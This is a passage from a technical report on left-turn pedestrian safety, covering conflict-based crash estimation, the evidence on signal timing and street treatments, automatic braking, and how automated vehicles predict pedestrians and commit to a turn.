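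Drivers in Changsha appear much less willing to yield than drivers in Oregon, but the studies counted different encounters, so their results can't be compared fairly. The Oregon team included drivers who passed well behind a pedestrian when neither slowed. The Changsha team excluded those encounters and included pedestrians who stopped, some of whom a limit on post-encroachment time (PET) would have missed.

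### Do conflicts predict crashes?

Conflicts are useful for safety work only if intersections with more or closer conflicts also have more crashes. There is some evidence that they do. For example, Lord's conflict counts in Hamilton showed the same pattern as the city's crash models. But Orfanou and colleagues conclude that researchers have not tested measures such as post-encroachment time (PET) and time to collision (TTC) well enough against real crashes.

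The simplest way to relate conflicts to crashes is to divide the number of crashes by the number of conflicts, as Bonneson and colleagues did. However, the ratio depends on how a conflict is defined, and it changes if drivers start to leave smaller margins. It also doesn't account for how close each conflict was, so a hundred post-encroachment times (PETs) of 4.5 seconds would predict as many crashes as a hundred of 1.2 seconds.

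Extreme value theory uses the closeness of the encounters as well as their number. Engineers use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a flood that happens once a century from a few decades of river levels. For a crosswalk, the method has four steps:

1. Measure the PET of every encounter and keep only the closest ones, such as those below 3 seconds.
2. Fit a curve to how quickly encounters become rarer as the PET gets shorter.
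3. Extend the curve to a PET of zero, where the second road user arrives before the first has left.
4. Multiply the resulting probability by the number of close encounters in a year to get the expected number of collisions.

Researchers can choose the closest encounters with a threshold, as in this example, or take the single closest one from each block of time, a method called block maxima. With a threshold of u seconds, the probability that an encounter below it is a collision is

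P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far below the threshold the PETs typically fall. The shape ξ describes the end of the curve, where the closest encounters are. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), and each further drop of the same size in PET makes encounters rarer by a constant factor. A positive ξ makes very close encounters more common than they would be if ξ were zero. A negative ξ sets a minimum PET, and the probability of a collision is zero if that minimum is above zero.

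Suppose that a crosswalk has 24,000 encounters a year with a PET below 3 seconds. Small differences in the fitted curve then lead to very different predictions:

| Scale σ | Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter is a collision | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 s | 0 | 1 in 163,000 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 s | 0 | 1 in 5,300 | 4.5 |
| 0.30 s | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 23 |
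| 0.30 s | −0.1 | none | 0 |

Changing the scale by 0.05 seconds raises or lowers the prediction by a factor of four to seven. Timing errors in video can exceed 0.05 seconds for a single encounter, although they partly average out over many encounters.

Close encounters also come in clusters. In *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval*, Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues studied left-turning vehicles and pedestrians at 15 intersections in a North American city. Automated video analysis recorded the shortest PET in every ten minutes, 12 hours a day for seven months of 2018. One short PET tended to follow another, probably because more people walk and drive at busy times. Researchers who treat such encounters as independent will be too confident in their results.

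A common solution is to keep only the closest encounter in each cluster. This left only 107 encounters at one intersection and made the results much less precise. Hewett and colleagues instead kept all the close encounters and modelled how each one was related to the next. Their thresholds at the first three intersections were between 4.9 and 6.0 seconds, so some of their "extreme" encounters would not have counted as conflicts in Oregon.

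Extreme value theory also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of an ordinary close encounter, and more data cannot fix the estimate if that is wrong. The assumption is plausible for a driver who regularly cuts behind pedestrians and one day misjudges the gap, but doubtful for one who never sees the pedestrian. If most short PETs come from drivers who are watching the pedestrian and most collisions come from drivers who aren't, a curve fitted to the first group is little help in estimating collisions by the second.

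### A test on a Miami corridor

Singh, Ali and Haque (2024), in *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety*, compared such predictions with crash records. They used recordings from sensors on automated test vehicles instead of roadside cameras. These sensors track other road users up to 200 metres away. The study mostly covered those other road users, so its results don't measure how well the automated vehicles drove.

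The corridor was Alton Road in Miami Beach, from 6th Street to 17th Street. Singh's thesis on the same work, *A Corridor-Level Pedestrian Crash Risk Assessment Framework Using Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Data* (2023), reports 6,533 recordings of 11 seconds each, or about 20 hours in total, containing 581 conflicts with PETs between 1.2 and 6 seconds. The thesis gives the corridor's length as 19 km, which must be an error for about 1.9 km, since the stretch is only eleven blocks long.

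| | Pedestrian crashes a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the closest encounter in each recording | 8.1 | 0 to 116 |
| Predicted from encounters below 2.8 seconds | 13.3 | 0 to 406 |
| Observed | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that both models give reasonable estimates and that the first is more accurate. The first model's estimate is close to the observed number, but an interval from 0 to 116 would fit almost any crash record, so the match is weak evidence that the method works.

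Singh rejected the simplest versions of the two models because they fitted less well, but they show how unstable the extrapolation is. With the average parameter values in the thesis, the simplest block model sets the shortest possible PET at about 0.05 seconds, which would make collisions impossible. The simplest threshold model predicts a collision in roughly one in 110 of the 175 closest encounters, or one or two collisions in 20 hours. The final models avoid these results by adjusting for traffic and, in the block model, for speed.

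The observed number is also uncertain. Singh collected seven years of crash records, but the standard formula gives the interval of 2.8 to 14.4 for seven crashes in a single year. Seven crashes a year for seven years would give an interval of about 5.2 to 9.3. If seven was the total for the whole period, the rate would be one a year and the better model's prediction would be eight times too high.

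Another problem is that the company that released the recordings selected scenes with difficult or unusual behavior, to help developers improve their driving software. Scaling up from such scenes to a whole year probably overstates the risk.

The thesis also reports higher estimated risk when vehicles were faster and pedestrians walked more slowly, and lower risk when more pedestrians and vehicles were nearby. Singh suggests that drivers notice larger numbers of pedestrians more easily and that heavy traffic slows everyone down. These results cover every kind of vehicle movement, including traffic going straight between intersections, so they may not hold for left turns.

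### Making the estimates more stable

In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues tried to make such predictions depend less on the researcher's choices. They used four hours of video from a signalised crosswalk in central Athens, which showed 2,844 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles, including all vehicle movements. They measured the shortest TTC in each interaction.

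Software first picked out unusual interactions and removed those that were too closely linked to others. The team then tested twelve thresholds and chose a time to collision (TTC) of about 1.0 second, where the fit stayed similar at neighbouring values. This left 54 interactions. They fitted four models to see how much the result depended on the type of curve.

| Model | Estimated share of interactions that reach crash level | Crashes a year |
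|---|---|---|
| Block maxima | 6.9% | 1.90 |
| Threshold | 2.1% | 0.57 |
| Threshold, Bayesian version | 2.1% | 0.57 |
| Alternative curve | 0.6% | 0.17 |

The observed rate was 0.571 crashes a year, equivalent to four crashes in seven years. The Bayesian model gives the same rate to three decimal places and the same 95% interval, 0.156 to 1.463.

This agreement almost certainly comes from scaling the estimates to the crash record. Kalantari and colleagues call their crash rates "anchor-calibrated", and dividing each rate by the model's estimated share gives nearly the same number, about 27 or 28. Without calibration, a share of 2.1% would mean around 50 crashes in four hours of video. The models therefore predict how crash risk might compare between interactions, while the number of crashes comes from the police record.

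The procedure for choosing a threshold is still useful because other researchers can repeat it and see why a particular threshold was chosen. But the four models differ by a factor of eleven on the same data, so choosing the threshold carefully does not remove the uncertainty about the curve.

A stronger test would set the scaling at one group of intersections and then use it to predict crashes at another. PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, has collected the right kind of data, PETs and crash records, for 15 intersections. But it chose six of them for their crash history and six for known conflicts, so the sample is not typical of the state's intersections.

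Ranking moments at one intersection by risk may be easier than predicting crashes. Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023), in *A Bayesian generalised extreme value model to estimate real-time pedestrian crash risks*, used video to estimate the risk in each signal cycle and separate safer cycles from riskier ones. Engineers could use such a ranking to decide when a crosswalk needs a different signal plan, even if the predicted number of crashes is wrong. They could also compare risk before and after a signal change, provided that the cameras, the definition of a conflict and the mix of traffic stay the same.

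## Do signal timing, street design and automatic braking reduce the harm?

Leading pedestrian intervals have the best crash evidence, with about 13% fewer pedestrian crashes across three US cities. Protected-only turns probably prevent more crashes per intersection, but engineers rarely use them where many people walk, so the estimates come from a handful of sites. Posts and rubber curbs that stop drivers from cutting the corner clearly slow turns, but there is less evidence on whether they reduce injuries. Automatic braking had no detectable effect on turning crashes in the main US field study.

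### Protected turns

Engineers usually report such results as a crash modification factor, which is the number of crashes expected with a treatment divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.87 means a 13% reduction, and a factor above 1 means an increase.

The largest study of left-turn phasing and pedestrians is FHWA's *Safety Evaluation of Protected Left-Turn Phasing and Leading Pedestrian Intervals* (2018), by Goughnour and colleagues. They gathered data from four North American cities, three of which had changed their left-turn signals. Using an empirical Bayes design, they predicted how many crashes each intersection would have had without the change, based on its earlier crash record and those of similar intersections. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

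| City | Intersections | Approaches changed | Of these, protected-only | Pedestrian crashes predicted | Pedestrian crashes observed | Factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 27 | 70 | 2 | 79 | 90 | 1.14 (0.85–1.42) |
| New York | 7 | 9 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 0.72 (0.33–1.10) |
| Toronto | 114 | 136 | 2 | 295 | 326 | 1.11 (0.99–1.23) |
| All three | 148 | 215 | 12 | 395 | 432 | 1.09 (0.96–1.22) |

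None of the pedestrian results is statistically significant. Crashes between vehicles that injured someone fell by about 6%, which is.

Nearly all of these approaches changed from permissive to protected-permissive phasing, which in the example cycle still leaves 30 seconds when drivers can turn while pedestrians cross. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a green arrow followed by an ordinary permissive turn does little for pedestrians, but very weak evidence about protected-only turns.

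Older research on vehicle crashes shows the same difference. In a review summarised by FHWA, Hauer put the factor for left-turn crashes at about 0.3 for a change to protected-only phasing and 1.0 for a change to protected-permissive phasing.

The effect on pedestrians may also depend on how many of them there are. FHWA fitted this relationship to the phasing data:

factor = e^1.4179 × (pedestrians crossing per day)^−0.1645

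The formula gives 1.33 at 1,000 pedestrians a day, 1.00 at about 5,500 and 0.81 at 20,000. Goughnour and colleagues suggest that at quiet crosswalks pedestrians may walk against the signal during the protected turn, or drivers may still be turning fast when the arrow ends and pedestrians start to cross. They call this speculation and warn against relying on the formula because they could not calculate its uncertainty.

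### The New York study of 68 intersections

Chen, Chen and Ewing (2012), in *Left-turn Phase*, compared 68 New York intersections that stopped using permissive-only phasing with a group that kept it. Protected-only phasing reduced left-turn crashes, but a possible increase in overtaking crashes offset this, and total crashes did not fall significantly.

The pedestrian results appear in Streetsblog NYC's *The Missing Piece in DOT’s Left-Turn Safety Plan* (2016), which describes a later version of the study. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 67% at the nine protected-only intersections. At the other 59, pedestrian injuries fell by 38%. (The article describes those 59 as having leading pedestrian intervals, but the study's own abstract makes clear that they had protected-permissive phasing.)

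Pedestrian injuries also fell by 25% in the comparison group, so the raw percentages overstate the effect. Dividing by the comparison group's change gives a factor of about 0.33/0.75 = 0.44 for protected-only phasing and 0.62/0.75 = 0.83 for protected-permissive phasing.

The New York and federal results conflict less than they seem to. The federal study's seven New York intersections were almost all protected-only, and their interval of 0.33 to 1.10 includes 0.44. The main disagreement is over protected-permissive phasing, which appears mildly helpful in New York but useless or slightly harmful in Chicago and Toronto. New York's crosswalks are much busier, and the federal formula predicts a benefit at busy crosswalks. New York also bans right turns on red almost everywhere, so drivers there have one less way to hit someone while the left-turn arrow is on.

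Or the New York benefit may not be real. Juan Martinez, a city official, told Streetsblog NYC that the study had too few intersections and only two years of data after the change. He also argued that a protected turn encourages drivers to turn fast, which would make any remaining collisions worse. The New York City Department of Transportation separately counted injuries at 34 intersections with new left-turn-only signals. Left-turning drivers injured 55 pedestrians and cyclists in the three years before and 37 in the three years after, a 33% drop that chance alone could nearly explain.

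### Why protected turns are hard to evaluate

Researchers at the University of Colorado Denver asked 32 mid-sized US cities how they control left turns. Few cities keep such records, and the resulting Mountain-Plains Consortium study covers four: St. Paul, Aurora, Cincinnati and Raleigh. Of 2,110 signalised intersections with left turns, 21% had at least one protected-only left turn, and at 6% all left turns were protected-only. Of the individual left-turn movements, 13% were protected-only, 20% protected-permissive and 67% permissive.

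Protected turns were scarcest where people walk most. The researchers divided neighbourhoods into four groups by how closely spaced their intersections were.

| Neighbourhoods | Left turns that are protected-only | Commuters who walk |
|---|---|---|
| Most widely spaced intersections | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Second group | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| Third group | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| Most closely spaced intersections | 5.8% | 3.3% |

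Of the intersections with a protected-only turn, 99% were on a street with four or more lanes, compared with 72% of the others. The protected-only intersections were also more than twice as likely to be on a street with a speed limit of 45 mph or higher.

This pattern can make protected turns look dangerous. Suppose a wide suburban road would have six pedestrian crashes in ten years without protected turns, but has four with them. A narrow downtown street with permissive turns has two in the same period. The suburban road has twice as many crashes as the downtown street, even though protected turns reduced its crashes by a third.

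The Colorado study had this problem. Neighbourhoods with more protected turns had more severe crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Among the quarter of neighbourhoods with the most severe crashes, the pattern mostly reversed, but only one of those differences, in the densest group, was statistically significant. The crash data also covered every kind of driver movement, so the study could easily have missed an effect on left turns.

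Cities could settle the question by installing protected turns at a random half of a list of busy crosswalks.

FHWA also gives no separate estimate for flashing yellow arrows, which it treats as one of several permissive displays, so this report has no measure of their effect on pedestrian crashes. There is little reason to expect a large change where a flashing arrow replaces a circular green. Where it replaces a protected turn, the best guide is an older Kentucky study of 58 intersections that switched from protected-only to permissive phasing. Left-turn crashes there rose from 1.1 to 2.1 per approach per year, according to the Mountain-Plains Consortium study, even though the sites had good visibility and moderate speeds. Those figures cover crashes of all kinds, mostly between vehicles.

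### Leading pedestrian intervals

In the federal study, Goughnour and colleagues estimated that leading pedestrian intervals reduce pedestrian crashes by 13% (a factor of 0.87, with a standard error of 0.05), so the true reduction is probably between 3% and 23%. They expected 581 pedestrian crashes at the 105 intersections without the change and counted 507. The factor was 0.81 at 56 sites in Chicago and 0.91 at 42 in New York. Charlotte's seven sites had only two pedestrian crashes after the change, too few to estimate an effect there.

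The change prevents about one pedestrian crash per intersection every ten years, but it costs only $200 to $1,200 for a simple retiming, compared with up to $28,000 for a new left-turn phase in Toronto.

Oddly, crashes of all kinds also fell by 13%, and only 74 of the roughly 430 crashes avoided involved a pedestrian. The interval holds drivers at red for a few extra seconds, which may make them less likely to meet someone running the light on the cross street. Or these intersections may have been becoming safer for unrelated reasons, in which case the estimate overstates the benefit to pedestrians.

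### New York's 56% and regression to the mean

New York has reported a much larger effect. At 104 intersections with leading pedestrian intervals, the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed or severely injured by left-turning drivers fell 56%, from 41 in three years to 18. The New York City Department of Transportation compared the same intersections before and after the intervals were added, but did not include intersections without them as a control.

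That design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. If drivers injure one pedestrian every three years on average at each of 1,000 identical intersections, about 80 of the intersections will by chance have three or more injuries in a given three years, with an average of 3.3. If the city changes the signals at those 80, their average over the next three years will be about 1.0 even if the new signals have no effect. A before-and-after comparison would show a 70% reduction.

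Real intersections differ in risk, so part of a bad record is deserved and the illusion is smaller. The empirical Bayes method estimates how much of the record to believe:

expected crashes = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed

w = 1/(1 + k × predicted)

"Predicted" is the number of crashes at a typical intersection with the same traffic and layout, and k measures how much the risk varies among such intersections. If a typical intersection has two crashes, this one had five and k is 0.25, then w is 0.67 and the expected number is three. Three crashes after the change would mean it had no effect, although a simple before-and-after comparison would show a 40% drop.

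Comparison sites show whether crashes were falling across the city anyway, because of lower speed limits or better cars. They correct for regression to the mean only if their crash records were equally bad to begin with.

Even the federal study may not have removed the problem completely. Its Chicago model includes a term that doubles the predicted pedestrian crashes at intersections that later received the interval. That term is right if those intersections were truly twice as risky, but if some of their excess crashes were due to chance, the model overestimates how many would have occurred without the interval, and so overstates the interval's benefit. The New York model has no such term, and the estimated effect there was about half as large.

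The 56% looks less solid beside the city's other counts from the same 104 intersections:

| Driver's movement | All injuries, before → after | Killed or severely injured, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 282 → 243 (−14%) | 41 → 18 (−56%) |
| Turning right | 113 → 102 (−10%) | 19 → 5 (−74%) |
| Going straight | 304 → 265 (−13%) | 40 → 40 (no change) |

Giving pedestrians a head start should mainly protect them from turning drivers, yet injuries fell almost as much among people hit by drivers going straight. Severe injuries did fall more among people hit by turning drivers, but there were so few that chance alone gives the 56% figure a range of about 24% to 75%, before accounting for how the city chose the sites. A modest real effect combined with chance would fit both columns.

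Later New York studies are larger. NYC DOT's *Safety Treatment Evaluation (2005-2018)* (2022) covers 1,446 leading pedestrian intervals and reports 18% fewer pedestrian injuries and 34% fewer pedestrians killed or severely injured. Severe injuries to people in vehicles fell by 29% at the same intersections, so factors largely unrelated to crosswalks may explain much of the improvement.

Columbia Mailman School's *New York City Intersections See One-Third Fewer Pedestrian Injuries* summarises a study of 6,003 intersections from 2013 to 2018, of which 2,869 received the interval. The study found 33% fewer pedestrian injuries, and 65% fewer fatal pedestrian crashes during the day. Its design is stronger than that of the city's own count because it includes untreated intersections. But that comparison does not obviously explain why the reduction in injuries is nearly double the city's 18%, since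 injuries citywide were roughly flat. New York's intervals last 7 seconds or more, longer than most, which might explain why the effect was larger than in Chicago.

The federal estimate of 13% seems the safest figure to plan with. But it applies to all pedestrian crashes, and it is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from preventing left-turn crashes.

### Turn bans and turn lanes

The New York City Department of Transportation used the same before-and-after method for other changes. The table counts pedestrians and cyclists injured by left-turning drivers in the three years before and the three years after each change. The last column shows the range that chance alone could produce if each injury is independent.

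| Change | Intersections | Before | After | Difference | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns banned | 51 | 113 | 67 | −41% | −56% to −20% |
| Left-turn lane added | 140 | 117 | 100 | −15% | −35% to +12% |
| Protected bicycle lane | 149 | 295 | 250 | −15% | −28% to 0% |

Only the turn bans produced a reduction clearly larger than chance. The count includes neighbouring intersections where drivers could still turn left, so the injuries did not just shift to those intersections. However, some of these places were on the city's high-crash list, where regression to the mean is strongest.

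Turn lanes had opposite results for the two groups. Left-turn injuries fell by 24% for pedestrians but rose from 10 to 19 for cyclists.

### Hardened centerlines and turn wedges

A hardened centerline is a row of rubber curbs and posts along the yellow line of the street the driver is entering, extending up to six feet into the intersection. It blocks the diagonal path, so the driver has to drive farther forward and turn more sharply. Where two one-way streets meet, there is no centerline, so engineers mark a wedge at the inside corner and line it with posts or rubber bumps.

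New York had installed such treatments at 1,236 intersections by the end of 2025, according to NYC DOT's *Turn Calming Program*. Drivers crossed the double yellow line 79% less often where the barrier reached the stop line, and did not cross it at all where the barrier reached the crosswalk. Average left-turn speeds fell by 53%.

That speed reduction is suspiciously large. The city's earlier study put the average left turn at 9.3 mph, and half of that is only slightly faster than a brisk walk. The city may have measured speeds at unusually fast corners.

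The best-controlled measurements come from Washington, D.C. In *The effects of left-turn traffic-calming treatments on conflicts and speeds*, Hu and Cicchino (2020) compared ten intersections that received hardened centerlines with eight that did not. Average left-turn speed fell by 9.8% relative to the control sites, and the odds of a driver turning faster than 15 mph fell by 67%. *Hardened Centerlines*, from Arlington County, Virginia, reports a similar change, with the share of drivers above 15 mph falling from 22% to 6%.

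A 10% cut in speed shortens braking distance by about 19%. Slowing down matters most for the fastest drivers, because a pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises from one in ten at 17 mph to one in four at 25 mph, according to IIHS's *Simple infrastructure changes make left turns safer for pedestrians* (2020).

Conflicts in Washington fell by 70%, counting only encounters in which a driver braked or swerved suddenly or a pedestrian had to stop short or dodge. This number deserves less weight than the speeds. The treated intersections averaged seven conflicts in six hours before the change and two after it, while the control sites stayed at about one. Two intersections with very high early counts produced most of the drop. Because the treated intersections started higher than the control sites, they had more room to fall by chance, and regression to the mean could account for part of the drop.

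The crash evidence also comes from New York, where NYC DOT's 2022 evaluation covered 107 treated intersections, all from the programme's first year. Pedestrian injuries fell by 17.5% and severe or fatal ones by 32.7%. The programme's web page gives 18% and 33%, so its figures probably still come from those 107 sites.

Injuries to people in vehicles rose by 14% at the same intersections, and total injuries did not change. Severe and fatal injuries to vehicle occupants rose from 7.3 to 11 a year, but NYC DOT considers these numbers too small to be reliable. It is still worth checking whether the increase is real, because a driver who turns more slowly spends longer in the oncoming lanes and is easier to hit from behind.

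### Automatic braking in turns

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect someone in the car's path and the driver has not reacted. On a straight road, the person is usually ahead of the car for several seconds, but in a left turn the person starts far to the side and the car swings towards them.

The quarter-circle turn used earlier to study windshield pillars shows how little time this can leave. The car follows a 10 m radius at 18 km/h and meets a pedestrian 3 m beyond the curve. In this example, the camera is level with the driver's eyes and 2 m behind the front bumper, and the car brakes at 6 m/s².

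| Pedestrian | Width of camera's view | Comes into view before impact | Time left to recognise the person and start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-direction | 50° | 1.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Same-direction | 100° | 2.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Opposite-direction | 50° | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Opposite-direction | 100° | 3.7 s (the whole turn) | 2.9 s |

A camera with a narrow field of view sees the opposite-direction pedestrian early but leaves almost no time to react to the same-direction one. The left pillar is also most likely to hide that same-direction pedestrian from the driver. A wider field of view largely fixes the camera's problem if nothing else blocks its view.

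The system must also forecast a curved path. If it projects a straight path, it will fail to predict a collision with the pedestrian for most of the turn. If it projects a path from the current steering angle, the forecast will be poor until the driver has finished turning the wheel. An unnecessary stop is also more dangerous here than on a straight road, because it can leave the car in front of oncoming traffic. Engineers therefore have good reason to delay braking until a collision is nearly certain.

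In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that vehicles with pedestrian braking had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes on real roads than similar vehicles without it. She found no evidence of a benefit when the vehicle was turning, though turning crashes were few enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. The turning result also may not hold for newer cars with wider-angle cameras, because the vehicles studied were from model years 2017 to 2020.

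Not all test programmes include turns. Euro NCAP's current tests cover most of the left-turn speeds discussed here. They affect a car's safety rating, but a manufacturer can still sell a car that does badly in them. The US standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024 is compulsory, but the car drives straight in all of its pedestrian tests, so a system that never brakes for pedestrians during a left turn could pass them.

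## How do automated vehicles make the turn, and how do they treat people crossing?

An automated vehicle tracks the people and vehicles around an intersection about ten times a second, predicts where each will go, and turns when those predictions indicate a gap in oncoming traffic and a clear exit crosswalk. It can watch oncoming traffic and the crosswalk at the same time, but it must still predict whether a person on the curb is about to step off. In recordings from test fleets, left turns seem to produce milder conflicts with pedestrians than right turns. Those recordings are several years old, and it is often unclear whether the car was driving itself.

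### What the turn requires

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 driving tasks for automated vehicles on highways, in cities and at freight hubs. Shinde and colleagues work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and describe the list as illustrative. They consider the unprotected left turn to have the highest safety load of the 21 because the vehicle must, in one movement, keep a safe gap from oncoming traffic, avoid people in the crosswalks and stay stable through the curve, while following both the law and the unwritten rules of courtesy. They base the ranking on this reasoning and give no crash data or measured score to support it.

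| Part of the turn | What the taxonomy requires |
|---|---|
| Before starting | The signal allows the turn, the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough, and nobody is in the crosswalk the car will cross |
| Detection | Time to collision with oncoming vehicles, people and their speeds in the near and far crosswalks, the signal and its countdown, and opposing left-turners |
| During the turn | Slow down to the yield point, follow a suitable curve, keep out of an occupied crosswalk and clear the intersection in time |
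| End of the turn | The car is centred in its new lane, and the intersection and crosswalk are behind it |

Taken literally, the starting condition would let the car go while someone on the curb is about to step off. The car would miss opposite-direction pedestrians who are still on the sidewalk when it starts, as would a human driver who checks only the crosswalk.

The taxonomy's suggested performance measures have a similar weakness. For oncoming traffic, they count every time the safety margin becomes too small. For pedestrians, they count only crashes and slow responses, so a car could pass half a second in front of someone without the event being counted.

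Shinde and colleagues leave the minimum gap as a variable for developers to set, and say it should be longer in poor visibility. In an example about changing lanes, they raise a similar limit by 20% for rain at night. The same increase would lengthen a required gap of 5.5 s to 6.6 s.

### Detecting and tracking people

*Steering the Future*, a doctoral dissertation by Alozi (2023) at McMaster University in Canada, describes the equipment on several test fleets. Most cars carried lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a ring of five to seven cameras on the roof. The recordings cover road users up to 200 m away. Software draws a box around each one and tracks it, as with roadside video, but the boxes are three-dimensional.

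Two consecutive frames give a poor estimate of a pedestrian's speed. At ten frames a second, a person walking at 1.2 m/s moves 12 cm between frames. If each measured position is off by up to 5 cm, the calculated speed could be anywhere from 0.2 m/s, a shuffle, to 2.2 m/s, a jog. Over a full second, the same errors give a range of only 1.1 to 1.3 m/s. Using more frames makes the estimate more accurate, but the software takes longer to detect that someone has suddenly started or stopped walking.

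### Predicting who will cross

A person on the northwest corner of the example intersection could cross the west leg, cross the north leg or stay where they are. Prediction software typically assigns a probability to each of several paths each person might take, and updates the probabilities as the person moves.

Suppose that half of the people standing at that corner when Walk comes on are about to cross the west leg. After two seconds, 20% of them are still standing there, as are 95% of everyone else. The probability that a person who has not moved will cross the west leg is then

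0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the person is standing still, the estimated chance that they will cross falls from 50% to 17%, which is still far too high for the car to turn as if nobody were there. That 17% includes people who are looking at a phone and may step off the curb without checking for cars.

Predictions get worse when road users have to react to one another. In *InterHub*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested leading prediction programs on four public collections of driving data, first on the full test sets and then on the 1,000 most intense interactions. One program had topped the public ranking run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. That program got the final position wrong by more than the allowed distance 19% of the time in the full test and 36% of the time in the intense interactions.

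That test covered vehicles, which can't stop or turn around within a step as a pedestrian can. The scoring was also generous, because it used only the best of each program's several guesses. A program could score well by including the right path at a very low probability, even though a car deciding whether to turn also needs the probability to be right.

### Finding a gap and committing

Before it turns, an automated vehicle can creep into the intersection, as human drivers do. In the earlier example, a car waiting 14 m from the exit crosswalk clears the southbound lanes 4.1 s after setting off. From 8 m further back, it would need about 5 s. If the next southbound car is 5.5 s away, creeping forward increases the margin from about half a second to 1.4 s. Creeping forward can also give the sensors a better view past opposing cars. But the car may still be in the intersection when the light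 turns yellow.

Once the car starts its turn, the only good places to stop are just before the southbound lanes and beyond the exit crosswalk. If it stops right before the crosswalk, its rear is still in the path of oncoming traffic. The car therefore commits to completing the turn at the last moment when it could still brake before the southbound lanes.

Contingency planning is one way to make this decision. The software compares several plans, each with a fallback, against each prediction of what people might do. Its basic rule is to choose the plan with the lowest expected cost:

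expected cost = sum of (probability of each prediction × cost of the plan if that prediction comes true)

In a hypothetical case, the car's front is 4 m from the southbound lanes and a pedestrian is standing at the edge of the northwest curb. The car accelerates at 2 m/s² and can brake at 6 m/s². If the pedestrian steps off within 1.6 s after the car starts moving and walks at 1.2 m/s, the car and the pedestrian will meet.

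The software takes half a second to recognise that the person has stepped off and to start braking, so the car can stop before the southbound lanes only if the person steps off within the first 1.2 s. If the person steps off between 1.2 and 1.6 s, the car has to stop in the path of oncoming traffic.

The table gives costs in seconds of delay. It treats stopping in the southbound lanes as equivalent to a delay of 1,000 s.

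| Plan | Steps off within 1.2 s (30%) | Steps off at 1.2–1.6 s (2%) | Lets the car pass (68%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next gap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Set off, ready to stop before the southbound lanes | 15 | 1,000 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Set off, assuming the person will wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 320 |

The car should wait, because setting off to see what the person does would not help enough. If the person is still standing there after 1.2 s, the chance that they step out late is 2 in 70, or 2.9%. Continuing then has an expected penalty of 29 s, compared with 15 s for stopping.

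If the probability of a late step were 0.2% instead of 2%, the second plan would have an expected penalty of only 6.5 s, and the car should set off. The decision depends on distinguishing 2% from 0.2%, which is difficult to test because at 0.2% a late step happens only twice in a thousand such encounters.

It also depends on the penalty assigned to stopping in front of oncoming traffic. At 0.2%, the car should go if that penalty is 1,000 s but wait if it is more than 2,750 s. Developers can reduce this dependence by adding a firm limit, such as never entering the southbound lanes if the chance of having to stop there is above 1%. Shinde and colleagues describe a related approach, in which software ranks possible paths using a prioritized list of rules, so a rule about pedestrian safety can override any saving in time.

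### Which human limits disappear?

Drivers in the Oregon simulator study looked at pedestrians less when there was more oncoming traffic. An automated vehicle's sensors cover the oncoming traffic and the crosswalk at the same time. No windshield pillar blocks the roof sensors' view of the crosswalk, but the car's own roof and hood can hide things close to the ground. This is one reason to put extra lidar on the front bumper, as Lyft and Argo AI did on their test cars.

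Other vehicles can still hide people, although a sensor on the roof can see over some of them. If the sensor is at height H and a vehicle of height h stands at distance d, the lowest point the sensor can see at a greater distance D is

H − (H − h) × D/d

Parked or waiting vehicles can hide pedestrians from an automated vehicle's sensors. If a sensor is 2 m above the road, a vehicle is 6 m away and a pedestrian is 12 m away in the same direction, the height of the vehicle determines how much of the pedestrian is visible. Over a sedan 1.45 m tall, the sensor can detect anything above 0.9 m, including an adult's upper body and the heads of many children. Over an SUV 1.8 m tall, it can detect only what is above 1.6 m, so a child would be hidden. A truck would hide an adult too. To be safe, the planning software has to allow for someone stepping out from behind these vehicles, even when the sensor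 has detected nobody.

People's intentions are also still uncertain, and pedestrians can't be sure what an automated vehicle will do either. In one recording that Alozi describes, an automated vehicle stopped for traffic and stayed stopped long after the road had cleared. A group of pedestrians gestured at it and started to cross only after a motorcycle had overtaken it. A human driver could have waved them across or made eye contact.

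Automated vehicles can also get caught in the middle of the turn. In June 2022, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was turning left in San Francisco when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, into its path. The robotaxi stopped partway through the turn. The oncoming car, which was speeding, went straight and hit it. Cruise updated the software in July and recalled it in 80 vehicles that September.

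The crash involved no pedestrian, but a person stepping into the exit crosswalk could cause the same sudden stop. The crash also shows that stopping is not always safe when a prediction is uncertain. A car already in the oncoming lanes may be safer if it keeps going, provided the crosswalk is clear.

### Pedestrian conflicts in test-fleet recordings

In *Active Road User Interactions With Autonomous Vehicles*, Alozi and Hussein (2023) searched sensor recordings from the United States, Canada and Singapore for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. The full study, included in the dissertation, covers about 1,400 hours of driving and 1,255 pedestrian conflicts with a post-encroachment time (PET) of 5 seconds or less.

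| Recordings | Hours | Pedestrian conflicts | Conflicts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
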